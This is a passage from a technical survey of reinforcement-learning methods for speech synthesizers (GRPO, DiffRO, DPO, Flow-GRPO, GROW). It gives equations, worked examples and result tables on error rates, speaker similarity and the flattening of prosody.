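4. An update makes the tokens of above-average utterances more probable and those of below-average ones less so.

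Suppose seven of eight rollouts get a reward of 0.9 and the eighth, which garbles a word, gets 0.5. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.132, so each good rollout has an advantage of +0.38 and the bad one has −2.65. When failures are rare, GRPO mostly works by making the failed rollout less likely.

The update maximizes

$$J=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,d_{i,t}\Big]$$

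Here ρ is a token's probability under the policy being updated divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Clipping keeps a single batch from moving the policy too far. With ε = 0.2, a token in a good rollout stops contributing to the gradient of the clipped objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a bad rollout stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%.

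The last term is the KL penalty, estimated one token at a time:

$$d=r-\log r-1,\qquad r=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}$$

If the policy has made a token twice as probable as the reference model does, r is 0.5 and d is 0.19.

Liu and colleagues write the objective without the clip. Omitting it makes no difference if each batch is used for only one update, because ρ is 1 when the gradient is computed. A developer who reuses batches to do less sampling should add the clip back.

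They used only 4,000 training sentences, about 90% of them Chinese or English. Training used groups of eight, a KL coefficient of 0.1 and the combined CER and likelihood reward described earlier. They trained Llasa-1B, whose tokens a codec decoder converts straight into sound, and the hybrid CosyVoice 2.

| Model and language | Error rate (%) | SIM | Naturalness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B, Chinese | 7.73 → 1.30 | 0.636 → 0.669 | No significant gain |
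| Llasa-1B, English | 4.95 → 2.17 | 0.578 → 0.580 | No significant gain |
| CosyVoice 2, Chinese | 1.41 → 1.07 | 0.753 → 0.753 | 4.42 → 4.58 |
| CosyVoice 2, English | 2.46 → 2.30 | 0.655 → 0.659 | 4.22 → 4.43 |
| CosyVoice 2, Japanese | 12.45 → 9.09 | 0.635 → 0.656 | 4.10 → 4.29 |
| CosyVoice 2, Korean | 8.58 → 6.16 | 0.670 → 0.680 | 4.18 → 4.30 |

Llasa-1B's error rate in Chinese fell by five sixths, as measured by a different speech recognizer from the one that supplied the reward. The model skips and garbles far fewer words than before.

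Ten native speakers per language rated 30 samples from each version of CosyVoice 2 and found the trained one more natural in all four languages. In English the gain was 0.21 points, although the error rate had barely moved. Llasa-1B's error rates fell much further, but listeners heard no significant gain in naturalness. The size of a drop in WER was therefore a poor guide to how natural listeners would find the speech. Liu and colleagues leave the reason for this mismatch to future work.

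GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, a problem that word-level rewards such as W3AR address. DPO has the same problem because its preference labels apply to whole utterances. Kotoge and Sasaki argue in *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* that this is too coarse for correcting pronunciation. They propose a method that targets individual tokens and doesn't need pairs of preferred and rejected utterances.

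Because the loss divides by the utterance length |yᵢ|, each token in a runaway utterance of 1,000 tokens gets an eighth of the weight of a token in a normal utterance of 125 with the same advantage. The rollouts that most need correcting may therefore receive the weakest correction per token.

### DiffRO

When the synthesizer says "beer" where the text has "pier", GRPO can fix the error only if another rollout says "pier". DiffRO computes how each token would have to change for a recognizer to assign "pier" a higher probability, and moves the policy in that direction.

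This requires a recognizer that reads speech tokens instead of audio. CosyVoice 2's developers had built its speech tokenizer by inserting a quantizer into the middle of a recognizer, so they used the second half of that recognizer, which could already turn tokens into text. Gao and colleagues trained a separate recognizer, adapted from SenseVoice, to read tokens. Its error rate on English Common Voice recordings is 11.3%, compared with 8.67% for SenseVoice on audio, because the tokens leave out part of the signal.

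The obstacle is sampling. A language model picks one code from its distribution at each step, and no gradient passes through a pick. The Gumbel-Softmax operation replaces the pick with a weighted blend. It adds random noise gₖ to the log-probability of each code k and applies a softmax with temperature τ:

$$\tilde\mu_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_k+g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_k=-\log(-\log u_k),\quad u_k\sim\text{Uniform}(0,1)$$

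If independent Gumbel noise gₖ is added to each log pₖ, the code with the largest sum is an exact sample from p. Suppose three codes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.5. The second code has the largest sum. Dividing the sums by a temperature τ and applying a softmax gives the weights for a blend of the codes. The weights are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.003 at τ = 0.5, and 0.11, 0.89 and practically zero at τ = 0.1. A lower temperature brings the blend closer to a choice of a single code but makes the gradients noisier.

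The token reader receives the blended tokens and steps through the target text, and the reward is the log-probability that it assigns to the correct text:

$$R=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(Y_n\mid Y_{<n},\,\tilde\mu_{1:T})$$

Every operation from the synthesizer's probabilities to R is differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation gives each token its own gradient. The KL penalty is also more exact than in GRPO because it sums over every code in the codebook at each position, instead of using only the sampled code.

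*CosyVoice 3* (Du, Gao et al., 2025) describes DiffRO with each prediction conditioned on ground-truth earlier tokens, as in pretraining. If the implementation follows this description, DiffRO can process all positions of an utterance in one pass without generating anything. However, the model then never trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, so a loop that begins only in free generation would not show up in training.

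Their report gives results for two model sizes and measures speaker similarity (SIM) with two encoders. For testing, Paraformer transcribed the Chinese audio and Whisper transcribed the English audio. Neither was used to compute rewards during training.

| Model and test | Error rate (%) | SIM, WavLM | SIM, ERes2Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, Chinese | 1.16 → 0.75 | 0.780 → 0.774 | 0.840 → 0.836 |
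| 0.5B, English | 2.02 → 1.76 | 0.718 → 0.695 | 0.790 → 0.783 |
| 0.5B, hard Chinese | 6.08 → 5.09 | 0.758 → 0.750 | 0.815 → 0.809 |
| 1.5B, Chinese | 1.12 → 0.71 | 0.781 → 0.775 | 0.837 → 0.836 |
| 1.5B, English | 2.21 → 1.45 | 0.720 → 0.695 | 0.789 → 0.784 |
| 1.5B, hard Chinese | 5.83 → 5.66 | 0.758 → 0.750 | 0.816 → 0.810 |

Reward training helped more where the synthesizer had been weaker. On a multilingual test, the smaller model's error rate in Korean fell from 12.8% to 4.02%. The larger model's rate fell from 5.69% to 4.01%, which left the two almost equal even though the larger model is three times the size. When the smaller model generated Korean speech in the voice of a Chinese reference recording, its error rate fell from 41.0% to 16.9%.

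SIM fell in all twelve comparisons in the table. Du and colleagues call the change minimal but also attribute it to "hacking", in which the model improves the rewarded score at the expense of others. "Minimal" is fair for Chinese but understates the drop for English under WavLM, where the smaller model lost 0.023, about a third of its earlier lead over CosyVoice 2. CosyVoice 2 lost more on a set of hard English sentences, where its SIM fell from 66.7 to 62.4 on a scale of 100 as its WER fell from 11.96% to 10.25%.

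A reward based only on recognition doesn't always lower SIM. Liu and colleagues also trained CosyVoice 2 without a similarity reward, and its SIM held steady or rose. But their training reduced the Chinese and English error rates by less than DiffRO did, so the fall in SIM under DiffRO may come from stronger optimization rather than from the method itself.

### Why the words change more than the voice

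In a hybrid system, reward training on the token stage can correct words and timing but has little control over timbre. The flow-matching stage takes timbre from the reference recording and a speaker vector, which are the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the rollouts have nearly the same voice whichever tokens the language model picks. The remaining differences in SIM are due more to delivery and randomness in the rendering than to timbre.

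The tokens also contain little that identifies a speaker. In the CosyVoice 2 report, Du and colleagues tried to train a speaker classifier on the tokenizer's internal features. It learned from the features before quantization but failed to converge on those after it. Their DPO experiment fits this, since SIM fell from 0.795 to 0.792 even though it was part of the criterion for choosing preference pairs.

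Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test, using audio quality in place of timbre. They rewarded CosyVoice 2's language model for producing tokens that a model that reads tokens would rate at a chosen quality level. When the target was 2 on a five-point scale, the token-based rating fell from 3.82 to 2.20. The finished audio's rating, from a separate network called DNSMOS, fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The later stages, trained on clean recordings, rendered clean speech from tokens meant to sound bad. Gao and colleagues found even weaker control over age and gender.

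Synthesizers whose tokens decode directly into sound behave differently because their tokens must also encode the voice. Koel-TTS is one of these, and rewarding SIM raised its similarity. Llasa-1B's SIM in Chinese rose without a similarity reward, but Liu and colleagues suspect that its original output was so garbled that the speaker encoder gave unreliable scores.

The separation in hybrids is incomplete. Gao and colleagues' token reader identified a speaker's gender with 92.5% accuracy, so some information about the voice survives in the tokens. The tokens also determine rhythm and probably much of the accent. If training on recognition makes rhythm and accent more standard, SIM can fall even though the timbre stage hasn't changed. This may have happened to CosyVoice 3 in English.

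In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, a report on Alibaba's successor to CosyVoice 3, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) first train the language model with rewards for content, duration, diversity and prosody. They reward speaker similarity only afterward, when they train the flow-matching stage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation*, a retrospective on the same family of systems, that developers don't need to run the compute-intensive rendering stage to correct failures they can detect in the tokens. For a hybrid system, separating the rewards this way is better than including speaker similarity in the token reward, where it mostly adds noise.

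### Cost, fresh samples and scorer mistakes

| | DPO | GRPO | DiffRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New utterances during training | None, unless the developer repeats the sampling | A group for every prompt | None if it uses existing earlier tokens |
| Main cost | Generating and scoring the pairs beforehand | Generating, rendering and scoring throughout | Training a token reader, then backpropagating through it |
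| Possible rewards | Anything that can rank outputs, including people | Any score a program can compute | Only differentiable models that read tokens |

DPO can require more computation than developers expect. Koel-TTS needed about 348,000 utterances before training could start, while one pass through Liu and colleagues' 4,000 sentences with GRPO takes 32,000. But a developer can generate DPO's utterances on any spare machines, keep them, and reuse them for runs with other settings. GRPO's rollouts become outdated as the policy changes. In a hybrid, they also have to pass through a flow-matching stage, which in CosyVoice 2 runs a network ten times for each utterance. Xiang and colleagues avoid this stage by computing all the language-model rewards from tokens.

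DiffRO needs the least computation per step and also did better than DPO in two direct comparisons. Starting from the same fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 model, Gao and colleagues obtained error rates of 1.09% in Chinese and 2.57% in English with DiffRO, compared with 1.27% and 3.28% with DPO. In the CosyVoice 2 report, an earlier version of the differentiable reward gave 1.29% and 3.53%, compared with 1.43% and 4.02% with DPO. Both comparisons are somewhat tilted toward DiffRO because the DPO pairs also had to satisfy a similarity criterion. Combining the two methods can lower the error rate further. In the CosyVoice 2 experiment, the hard-set error rate was 8.31% with DPO, 7.30% with the differentiable reward and 6.66% with both.

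DPO and GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally. When Asaria and colleagues tried prompts with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist", the model read only two in ten correctly within three attempts. DiffRO may avoid this limit because it needs no correct sample, but its reward model must be able to recognize the word from speech tokens. Du and colleagues found smaller gains on hard sentences than on ordinary ones, and think that rare words, tongue twisters and repetition are difficult for the reward model too.

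The methods also differ in how much a scorer's mistakes can harm training. With DPO, a recognizer that misjudges an utterance corrupts one preference pair. The policy can learn a bias present throughout the dataset, as it may have with repeated phrases, but it can't learn to exploit scoring errors absent from the pairs, because nothing scores its later outputs. The developer can also inspect the pairs, or rescore them with a second recognizer, before training.

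GRPO has no such protection against scorer errors. The scorers rate new outputs as the policy changes, and any kind of speech they overrate gets a positive advantage as soon as it appears in a rollout. The only safeguard is that the scorers usually rate the finished audio.

DiffRO is probably the method most exposed to weaknesses in the token reader. Its gradient leads directly to whatever changes raise the reader's score, including changes no listener would hear, so training doesn't have to find a weakness by chance. The reader may also receive blends of codes that no real recording would produce. In the quality experiment, the rating was 2.20 from the tokens but 3.77 from the audio. Developers using DiffRO should therefore render and score audio at every checkpoint, and never judge progress by the training reward.

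Xiang and colleagues combine GRPO and DiffRO in a way that limits this risk. They apply DiffRO's gradient only to rollouts whose GRPO advantage is zero or higher, so it refines outputs that are already at least average under a broader reward. They also exclude extreme failures, such as endless repetition, from the GRPO updates to keep training stable. They still found that lowering error rates "consistently comes at the expense of speech naturalness and expressiveness", and chose not to aim for the lowest rate. Their system has a CER of 0.84% on the Chinese *Seed-TTS* test, slightly worse than the 0.71% that CosyVoice 3 reached a year earlier.

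## Training flow-matching and diffusion models

In a hybrid synthesizer, or one with no token stage, a speaker-similarity reward is effective only when it is used to train the flow-matching model. GRPO does not work on flow-matching models without modification.

Each step of generation, from noise at t = 0 to finished audio features at t = 1, has the form

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+v_\theta(x_t,t)\,\Delta t$$

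The only random choice is the initial noise. Different noise gives different utterances, so a developer can still sample and score a group of rollouts. But GRPO's update requires the ratio of each step's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and here each step has only one possible outcome. If a feature has the value 0.4 and its velocity is 1.5, a step of 0.1 always takes it to 0.55. An updated model with a velocity of 1.7 takes it to 0.57, which the old model could never have produced from that point, so the ratio is undefined. The finished utterance does have a probability density, but computing it requires tracking how the velocity field stretches and compresses space along the whole path, which is too slow for training.

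### Making each step random

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *F5R-TTS*, changed what the network predicts. Their model is based on F5-TTS, an open flow-matching synthesizer. Instead of a single velocity, it outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each feature, and training minimizes

$$\frac{(\mu-u)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma,\qquad u=x_1-x_0$$

where x₀ is noise and x₁ is real speech. Each step then has a Gaussian probability, and GRPO can proceed.

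Sun and colleagues pretrained the model on 7,226 hours of Mandarin for a million updates, then ran 1,100 updates of GRPO with rewards for WER and SIM. On the ordinary Chinese *Seed-TTS* test, WER fell from 2.01% to 1.48% and SIM rose from 0.689 to 0.730. On the hard sentences, WER fell from 11.48% to 10.63%. With noisy reference recordings, WER fell from 2.35% to 1.54%, although they did not report how much of the noise the cloned speech reproduced. The evaluation used a different recognizer and speaker encoder from those in the reward, so the gains are not limited to the models used in training.

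The drawback is that a developer who already has an ordinary flow-matching model can't use this method without pretraining a new one. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and add that F5R-TTS used a single rollout per prompt. The advantage is then computed across different sentences, so it partly reflects how easy each sentence is.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, made an existing image generator random without changing its network. Their sampler adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the velocity to compensate. In the time order used here, the step becomes

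$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\,(x_t-t\,v_\theta)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}}$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a sets its strength. The expression x_t − t·v is the model's estimate of the initial noise x₀. The correction removes some of that estimated noise to make room for the new noise. With small steps and an accurate velocity, the samples at each t have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler.

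With the feature at 0.4 again, t = 0.5, v = 1.5 and a = 0.7, the estimated noise is 0.4 − 0.75 = −0.35, so the correction raises the velocity to 1.67. The next value is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.567 and standard deviation 0.221. If the draw is 0.70 and the rollout later earns a high reward, an update might raise v to 1.7, which moves the mean to 0.592 and makes that draw about 6% more likely. GRPO uses the ratio of the draw's new probability density to its old one, here about 1.06. The KL penalty is also simple to compute, because for two Gaussians with the same standard deviation it is proportional to the squared difference between the two models' velocities.

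In the image experiments, rewards rose slowly at a noise level of a = 0.1 and fastest at about 0.7. Much larger values ruined the images, and training failed. Samples used for training could be rougher than final outputs, and generating them in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

In these experiments, the KL penalty also limited two problems that the reward alone would not have revealed. On a test of whether images contain the requested objects, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty, but a separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was a model of human preferences, omitting the penalty left image quality intact but made the outputs converge on a single style.

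Wang and colleagues applied the method to speech, where it raised speaker similarity in CosyVoice 3.0 and F5-TTS. They randomize only two early steps per rollout and train on those, which saves computation.

### Backpropagating through a few-step generator

*DMOSpeech* (Li, Kumar and Jin, 2024) explains why passing gradients back from a recognizer, as DiffRO does, is difficult with a diffusion model. Backpropagating through dozens of sampling steps takes a lot of computation and gives unstable gradients. Scoring a partly generated utterance doesn't help either, because the early steps are too noisy to contain intelligible speech.

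Their solution was to shorten the sampler. They started with a model that took 128 steps and distilled it into a student that takes four. Distillation here means training the student so that the distribution of its outputs matches that of real speech, as estimated by the original model. They also trained a recognizer and a speaker encoder to read the synthesizer's compressed audio features directly, and added two losses:

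$$-\log p(\text{text}\mid \hat x)\;+\;\big(1-\cos(\mathbf e_{\text{ref}},\mathbf e_{\hat x})\big)$$

Here x̂ is the student's output and the **e** vectors come from the speaker encoder. The recognizer's loss started after 5,000 updates and the encoder's after 10,000, so that the student could first learn to produce intelligible speech.

| Model | WER (%) | SIM | Naturalness (1–5) | Voice similarity (1–5) | Pitch variation |
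|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 128 steps | 9.51 | 0.55 | 4.22 | 4.03 | 0.70 |
| Student, neither loss | 5.67 | 0.53 | 4.19 | 3.69 | 0.61 |
| Student, recognizer loss | 1.79 | 0.55 | 4.25 | 3.73 | 0.57 |
| Student, speaker loss | 6.62 | 0.70 | 4.07 | 4.35 | 0.61 |
| Student, both losses | 1.94 | 0.69 | 4.27 | 4.35 | 0.58 |

The naturalness and voice-similarity scores are listeners' ratings. Pitch variation is the spread of F0 relative to its mean over 50 versions of the same sentence.

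The right baseline is the student trained without the added losses. The original model is a poor baseline because its high WER comes largely from faulty segmentation of its training data, which taught it to cut off the ends of about 10% of utterances. Compared with the baseline student, adding the speaker loss alone raised similarity but made the speech less natural and harder to recognize. Adding the recognizer loss as well fixed both problems. Most of the reduction in pitch variation came from distillation, not from the two losses.

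The recognizer used in the evaluation was independent of the one used in training, but the speaker encoder was not, because Li and colleagues had partly trained their own encoder to imitate it. The listeners' ratings are better evidence that similarity improved, but listeners rated real recordings of the same speakers only 3.51 for voice similarity, compared with 4.35 for the clones. They were probably rating resemblance to one clip, which is also what the encoder measures.

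Direct gradients also do not change the length of the utterance, which DMOSpeech sets before generation from the number of phones in the text and the speaking rate of the reference recording.

### Weighting finished samples

Reward-weighted regression treats a finished rollout as if it were a real recording. The trainer mixes the rollout with fresh noise, has the model predict the velocity as in pretraining, and multiplies the loss by a weight that grows with the reward. This requires no step probabilities or differentiable scorers. Any sampler works, because the loss doesn't depend on the sampling steps that produced the rollout.

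Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, analyzed what happens when each round of training draws its samples from the latest model. They often use the weight exp(τr), where r is the reward and τ sets how strongly it counts. If the model fits the weighted loss perfectly, each round multiplies the probability of every output by its weight, up to a common factor. With τ = 10, the probability of an output with reward 0.74 grows by a factor of 1.5 per round relative to one with reward 0.70, and by a factor of 55 over ten rounds. Eventually the model produces only the output with the highest reward.

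To prevent this collapse, Fan and colleagues penalize the squared difference between the model's velocity and that of the frozen pretrained model. This penalty limits the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two models' outputs, which measures how far one model's samples would have to move to match the other's. Flow-GRPO's KL term penalizes nearly the same thing, but with a different weighting over time.

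In early work on speech, *DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) trained WaveGrad 2, a diffusion synthesizer that generates waveforms directly, to raise its score from UTMOS, which predicts listener ratings. Reward-weighted regression and a policy-gradient method without a penalty did not improve the speech, but three methods that penalized departures from the original model or its training loss did. Reward-weighted regression also failed to improve over time in the image experiments of Liu and colleagues, whereas DPO and fine-tuning on the best samples improved.

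More recent systems learn from bad samples as well as good ones. *SwanVoice* and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* both use DiffusionNFT, which contrasts high-reward and low-reward samples within the flow-matching loss. Li and colleagues chose it over Flow-GRPO for SwanVoice because it needs only finished samples and their rewards, not a record of the sampling path. *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2025) instead uses preference pairs, adapting DPO to models that generate speech patch by patch.

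### How GROW works

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GROW*, give the clearest account of why weighted regression had given disappointing results and how to fix it. They used DiTAR, which generates speech in patches of a tenth of a second, with flow matching within each patch. Randomizing the sampler is particularly awkward for DiTAR because the trainer would have to store and score random steps in every patch.

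For each prompt, GROW samples eight rollouts, scores them on 1 − WER and on the speaker cosine, and combines the two in the standardized sum described earlier. The result, w_k, serves as the advantage of rollout k, but it multiplies the flow-matching loss instead of a probability ratio. With x₁ now the features of the rollout, and the noise x₀, the time t and the blend x_t formed as in pretraining, the trainer minimizes

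$$L=\sum_k w_k\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

where x₀, x₁, x_t and t differ from rollout to rollout. The first sum pulls the model toward rollouts with positive weights and pushes it away from those with negative weights. The second sum is Fan and colleagues' penalty, the anchor, with v_ref the velocity of the reference model.

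The four rollouts from the earlier example show what goes wrong with exponential weights. The table uses only their cosines, whose mean is 0.73. A is each cosine's difference from that mean, and σ is the standard deviation of the cosines.

| Rollout | Cosine | exp(A) | A/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.01 | +0.45 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.03 | +1.34 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.99 | −0.45 |

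With exponential weights and τ = 1, the model learns from the worst rollout almost as strongly as from the best. Any such set of weights splits into an average and deviations from it:

$$\sum_k w_k\ell_k=\bar w\sum_k\ell_k+\sum_k(w_k-\bar w)\,\ell_k$$

where ℓ_k is the flow-matching loss on rollout k. The first term trains the model to imitate its own output, good and bad alike. Only the second depends on which rollouts scored better. A pretrained synthesizer's scores for one sentence lie close together, so the deviations here are about 0.03 at most, against an average of 1.

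A larger τ would increase the contrast between weights, but no single value suits every group. With τ = 50, the best of these rollouts gets 20 times the weight of the worst, but in a group whose cosines differ by only 0.001, the best gets just 5% more weight than the worst. Dividing by σ adapts the scale to each group, and subtracting the mean removes the imitation term.

Negative weights create a different problem. A squared error has a minimum but no maximum, so the model can keep lowering the loss on a bad rollout by making its prediction worse without limit. Suppose an input x_t is so noisy that any of the G rollouts could have produced it, and write u_k for the target velocity x₁ − x₀ of rollout k. The weights sum to zero, so the terms in v² cancel and the loss falls forever as v moves in one direction. With the anchor, there is a minimum at

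$$v=v_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta G}\sum_k w_k u_k$$

which is the reference velocity, shifted toward the better rollouts by an amount that β controls.

The anchor doesn't guarantee stability for less noisy inputs, which clearly belong to one rollout. If that rollout's weight is −1 and β is 0.025 (GROW's default), the negative term outweighs the anchor and the loss still has no minimum. Training therefore also depends on making only a limited number of small updates. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ for several hundred updates.

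### What GROW achieved

Yang and colleagues trained on 30,000 English and Chinese prompts. For comparison, they trained the same pretrained DiTAR with a version of Flow-GRPO that randomizes three steps per patch. The table gives results for models trained on rollouts with ten sampling steps. All tests used 32 steps.

| Test set | WER (%): pretrained | Flow-GRPO | GROW | SIM: pretrained | Flow-GRPO | GROW |
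|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, English | 2.373 | 2.332 | 1.927 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| *Seed-TTS*, English | 2.406 | 1.728 | 1.763 | 0.663 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| *Seed-TTS*, Chinese | 1.269 | 1.180 | 0.983 | 0.717 | 0.738 | 0.742 |
| Average | 2.016 | 1.747 | 1.558 | 0.676 | 0.707 | 0.715 |

The evaluation used the same recognizers and speaker encoder as the reward, so some of these gains may be specific to those scorers. UTMOS, which was not part of the reward, rose by 0.02 on average with GROW and fell by 0.04 with Flow-GRPO. This is mild evidence that GROW did not damage the speech, but UTMOS is an automatic predictor, and Yang and colleagues ran no listening test.

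GROW reportedly trains 2.9 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, but this compares ten-step rollouts with 32-step ones. With equal numbers of steps, GROW is only about 1.1 times as fast. Generating rollouts takes most of the training time under either method. A five-second utterance has 50 patches, and each sampling step runs the flow-matching network twice for each patch, so 32 steps require 3,200 passes and ten require 1,000. GROW's main advantage is that it tolerates rough rollouts better. With five steps, it still lowered average WER by 0.413 points, compared with 0.196 for Flow-GRPO.

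### Which choices mattered

The next table shows how the average gains over the pretrained model changed when Yang and colleagues altered one setting at a time.

| Setting | Fall in WER (points) | Rise in SIM |
|---|---|---|
| Default (β = 0.025) | 0.458 | 0.039 |
| Weights exp(τA) | 0.199 | −0.003 |
| Weights exp(τr), scaled to sum to 1 | 0.095 | 0.000 |
| No anchor (β = 0) | 0.134 | −0.003 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.344 | 0.030 |
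| β = 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.020 |
| β = 1 | 0.068 | 0.004 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.362 | 0.035 |
| Rollouts without guidance | 0.465 | 0.033 |
| Loss on the guided velocity | 0.094 | 0.007 |
| WER reward only | 0.452 | 0.001 |
| SIM reward only | 0.249 | 0.043 |

Exponential weights barely changed SIM, as the analysis predicts, and no combination of τ and β that Yang and colleagues tried raised it above the pretrained level. Within a group, the weights in the two exponential rows differ only by a common factor, yet the WER gains differ by 0.1 points. This suggests that differences of about 0.1 points elsewhere in the table deserve little confidence.

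The anchor needs to be weak but present. Without it, SIM did not rise and WER fell only slightly, while at β = 1 the model hardly changed. Raising the learning rate did not make up for a stronger anchor. At β = 0.1, a learning rate five times the default reduced the WER improvement from 0.360 to 0.231. The best settings probably depend on the model, since *RAWD-TTS* (Maslov, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) used signed weights without an anchor to train a synthesizer that fills in masked tokens.

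Many flow-matching systems sample with classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the velocities predicted with and without the text and reference recording. GROW uses guidance to generate rollouts but trains only the ordinary conditional prediction. Applying the loss to the guided velocity instead removed most of the gains. Turning guidance off during rollouts slightly reduced speaker similarity but halved the computation. Wang and colleagues found that training converged faster without guidance.

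The last row is the most informative for judging the rewards. Yang and colleagues rewarded SIM alone there, so the WER drop of 0.249 points can't come from exploiting the recognizers. They suggest that speech closer to the reference speaker is also cleaner and easier to recognize. Garbled rollouts may also tend to have low cosines, in which case selecting for similarity would remove some of them. In DMOSpeech, the speaker loss alone raised WER. Its gradients could push the output toward anything that raised the cosine, while GROW could only favor utterances the model had already produced.

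## Flattened pitch and phrasing

Most written sentences can be read aloud in several ways. A speaker can read "the ferry leaves the north pier at nine every morning" with the stress on "north" or on "nine", with or without a pause after "pier", and over a wide or narrow range of pitch. All of these readings can have a WER of zero, but a synthesizer trained to lower WER may produce only the plainest of them. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* reports that in role-play speech, rewarding content alone typically gave flat delivery, while rewarding style alone made the words less accurate.

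### How a recognizer reward narrows delivery

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known form of the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β. For two rollouts y and y′ of the same prompt, with rewards R,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)-R(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

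If two readings earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, and the optimal policy produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. Ties therefore do no harm at the optimum, but small differences in reward can. Suppose the reference model reads a sentence plainly and expressively equally often, and the recognizer's likelihood gives the plain reading a reward of 0.93 and the expressive one 0.91. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the plain reading 1.2 times as often as the expressive one. With β = 0.01, the value in *M5-TTS*, the ratio is 7.4. GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the gap between the two readings becomes 1, and the ratio at β = 0.1 rises to about 22,000. Real training stops far short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

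Training can also increase the probability of common readings relative to rare ones that score just as well. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes. For outcomes i and j, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) changes at the rate pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ, where p is an outcome's current probability and A its advantage. Suppose 60% of rollouts are plain and correct, 30% are expressive and correct, and 10% are garbled, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct readings have an advantage of 0.1. The rate for plain versus expressive readings is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the plain reading becomes more likely relative to the expressive one.

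This drift slows as garbled rollouts become rare, because the advantages then shrink, and a KL penalty also counteracts it. But plain readings are probably already more common than expressive ones when this training begins. Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *HPRO*, a paper on emotional synthesis, that supervised training tends to produce averaged prosody.

Some evidence suggests that recognizers score plain speech higher, but it is not conclusive. *Which words are hard to recognize?* (Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning, 2010) found that two recognizers of the time made more errors on words with extreme prosody. For *SpeechSense* (2026), a collection of synthetic speech expressing different attitudes, Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 7.98% on sarcastic test utterances and 3.70% overall. In *ASR for Affective Speech* (Wu and Lee, 2026), three synthesizers read LibriSpeech texts in five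 emotional styles. Average WERs were 3.7% to 9.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original human recordings. Some of those errors must come from the synthesizers rather than the emotion. EmoVoice, the synthesizer with the highest WER, also scored mostly low on arousal in the paper's analysis.

Before training, a developer can test whether the reward from a particular recognizer penalizes flat pitch. *Exploring the Importance of F0 Trajectories for Speaker Anonymization* (2021) describes how to flatten a recording by averaging F0 over the voiced segments and setting every voiced segment to that average. The developer can flatten a few hundred correct utterances this way and compare their rewards with those of the same utterances resynthesized at their original pitch, since the processing itself may change the score. If the flat versions score as high, the reward does not penalize the loss of pitch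 movement. If they score higher, training will tend to remove pitch movement.

### A monotone call-center voice

The clearest published case of flattening is a Korean synthesizer that Shin, Ahn and colleagues describe in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*. They continued training Llasa-1B on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls. Next they ran GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts, with a reward that combined CER and recognizer log-likelihood.

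Shin and colleagues built KoCC-TTS, an evaluation set of 50 utterances from real calls. In blind comparisons, 27 raters cast 596 votes on which of two samples sounded more natural in pitch and flow, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | CER (%) | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on CER and likelihood | 2.20 | 754 |
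| GRPO with SIM added | 42.63 | 879 |
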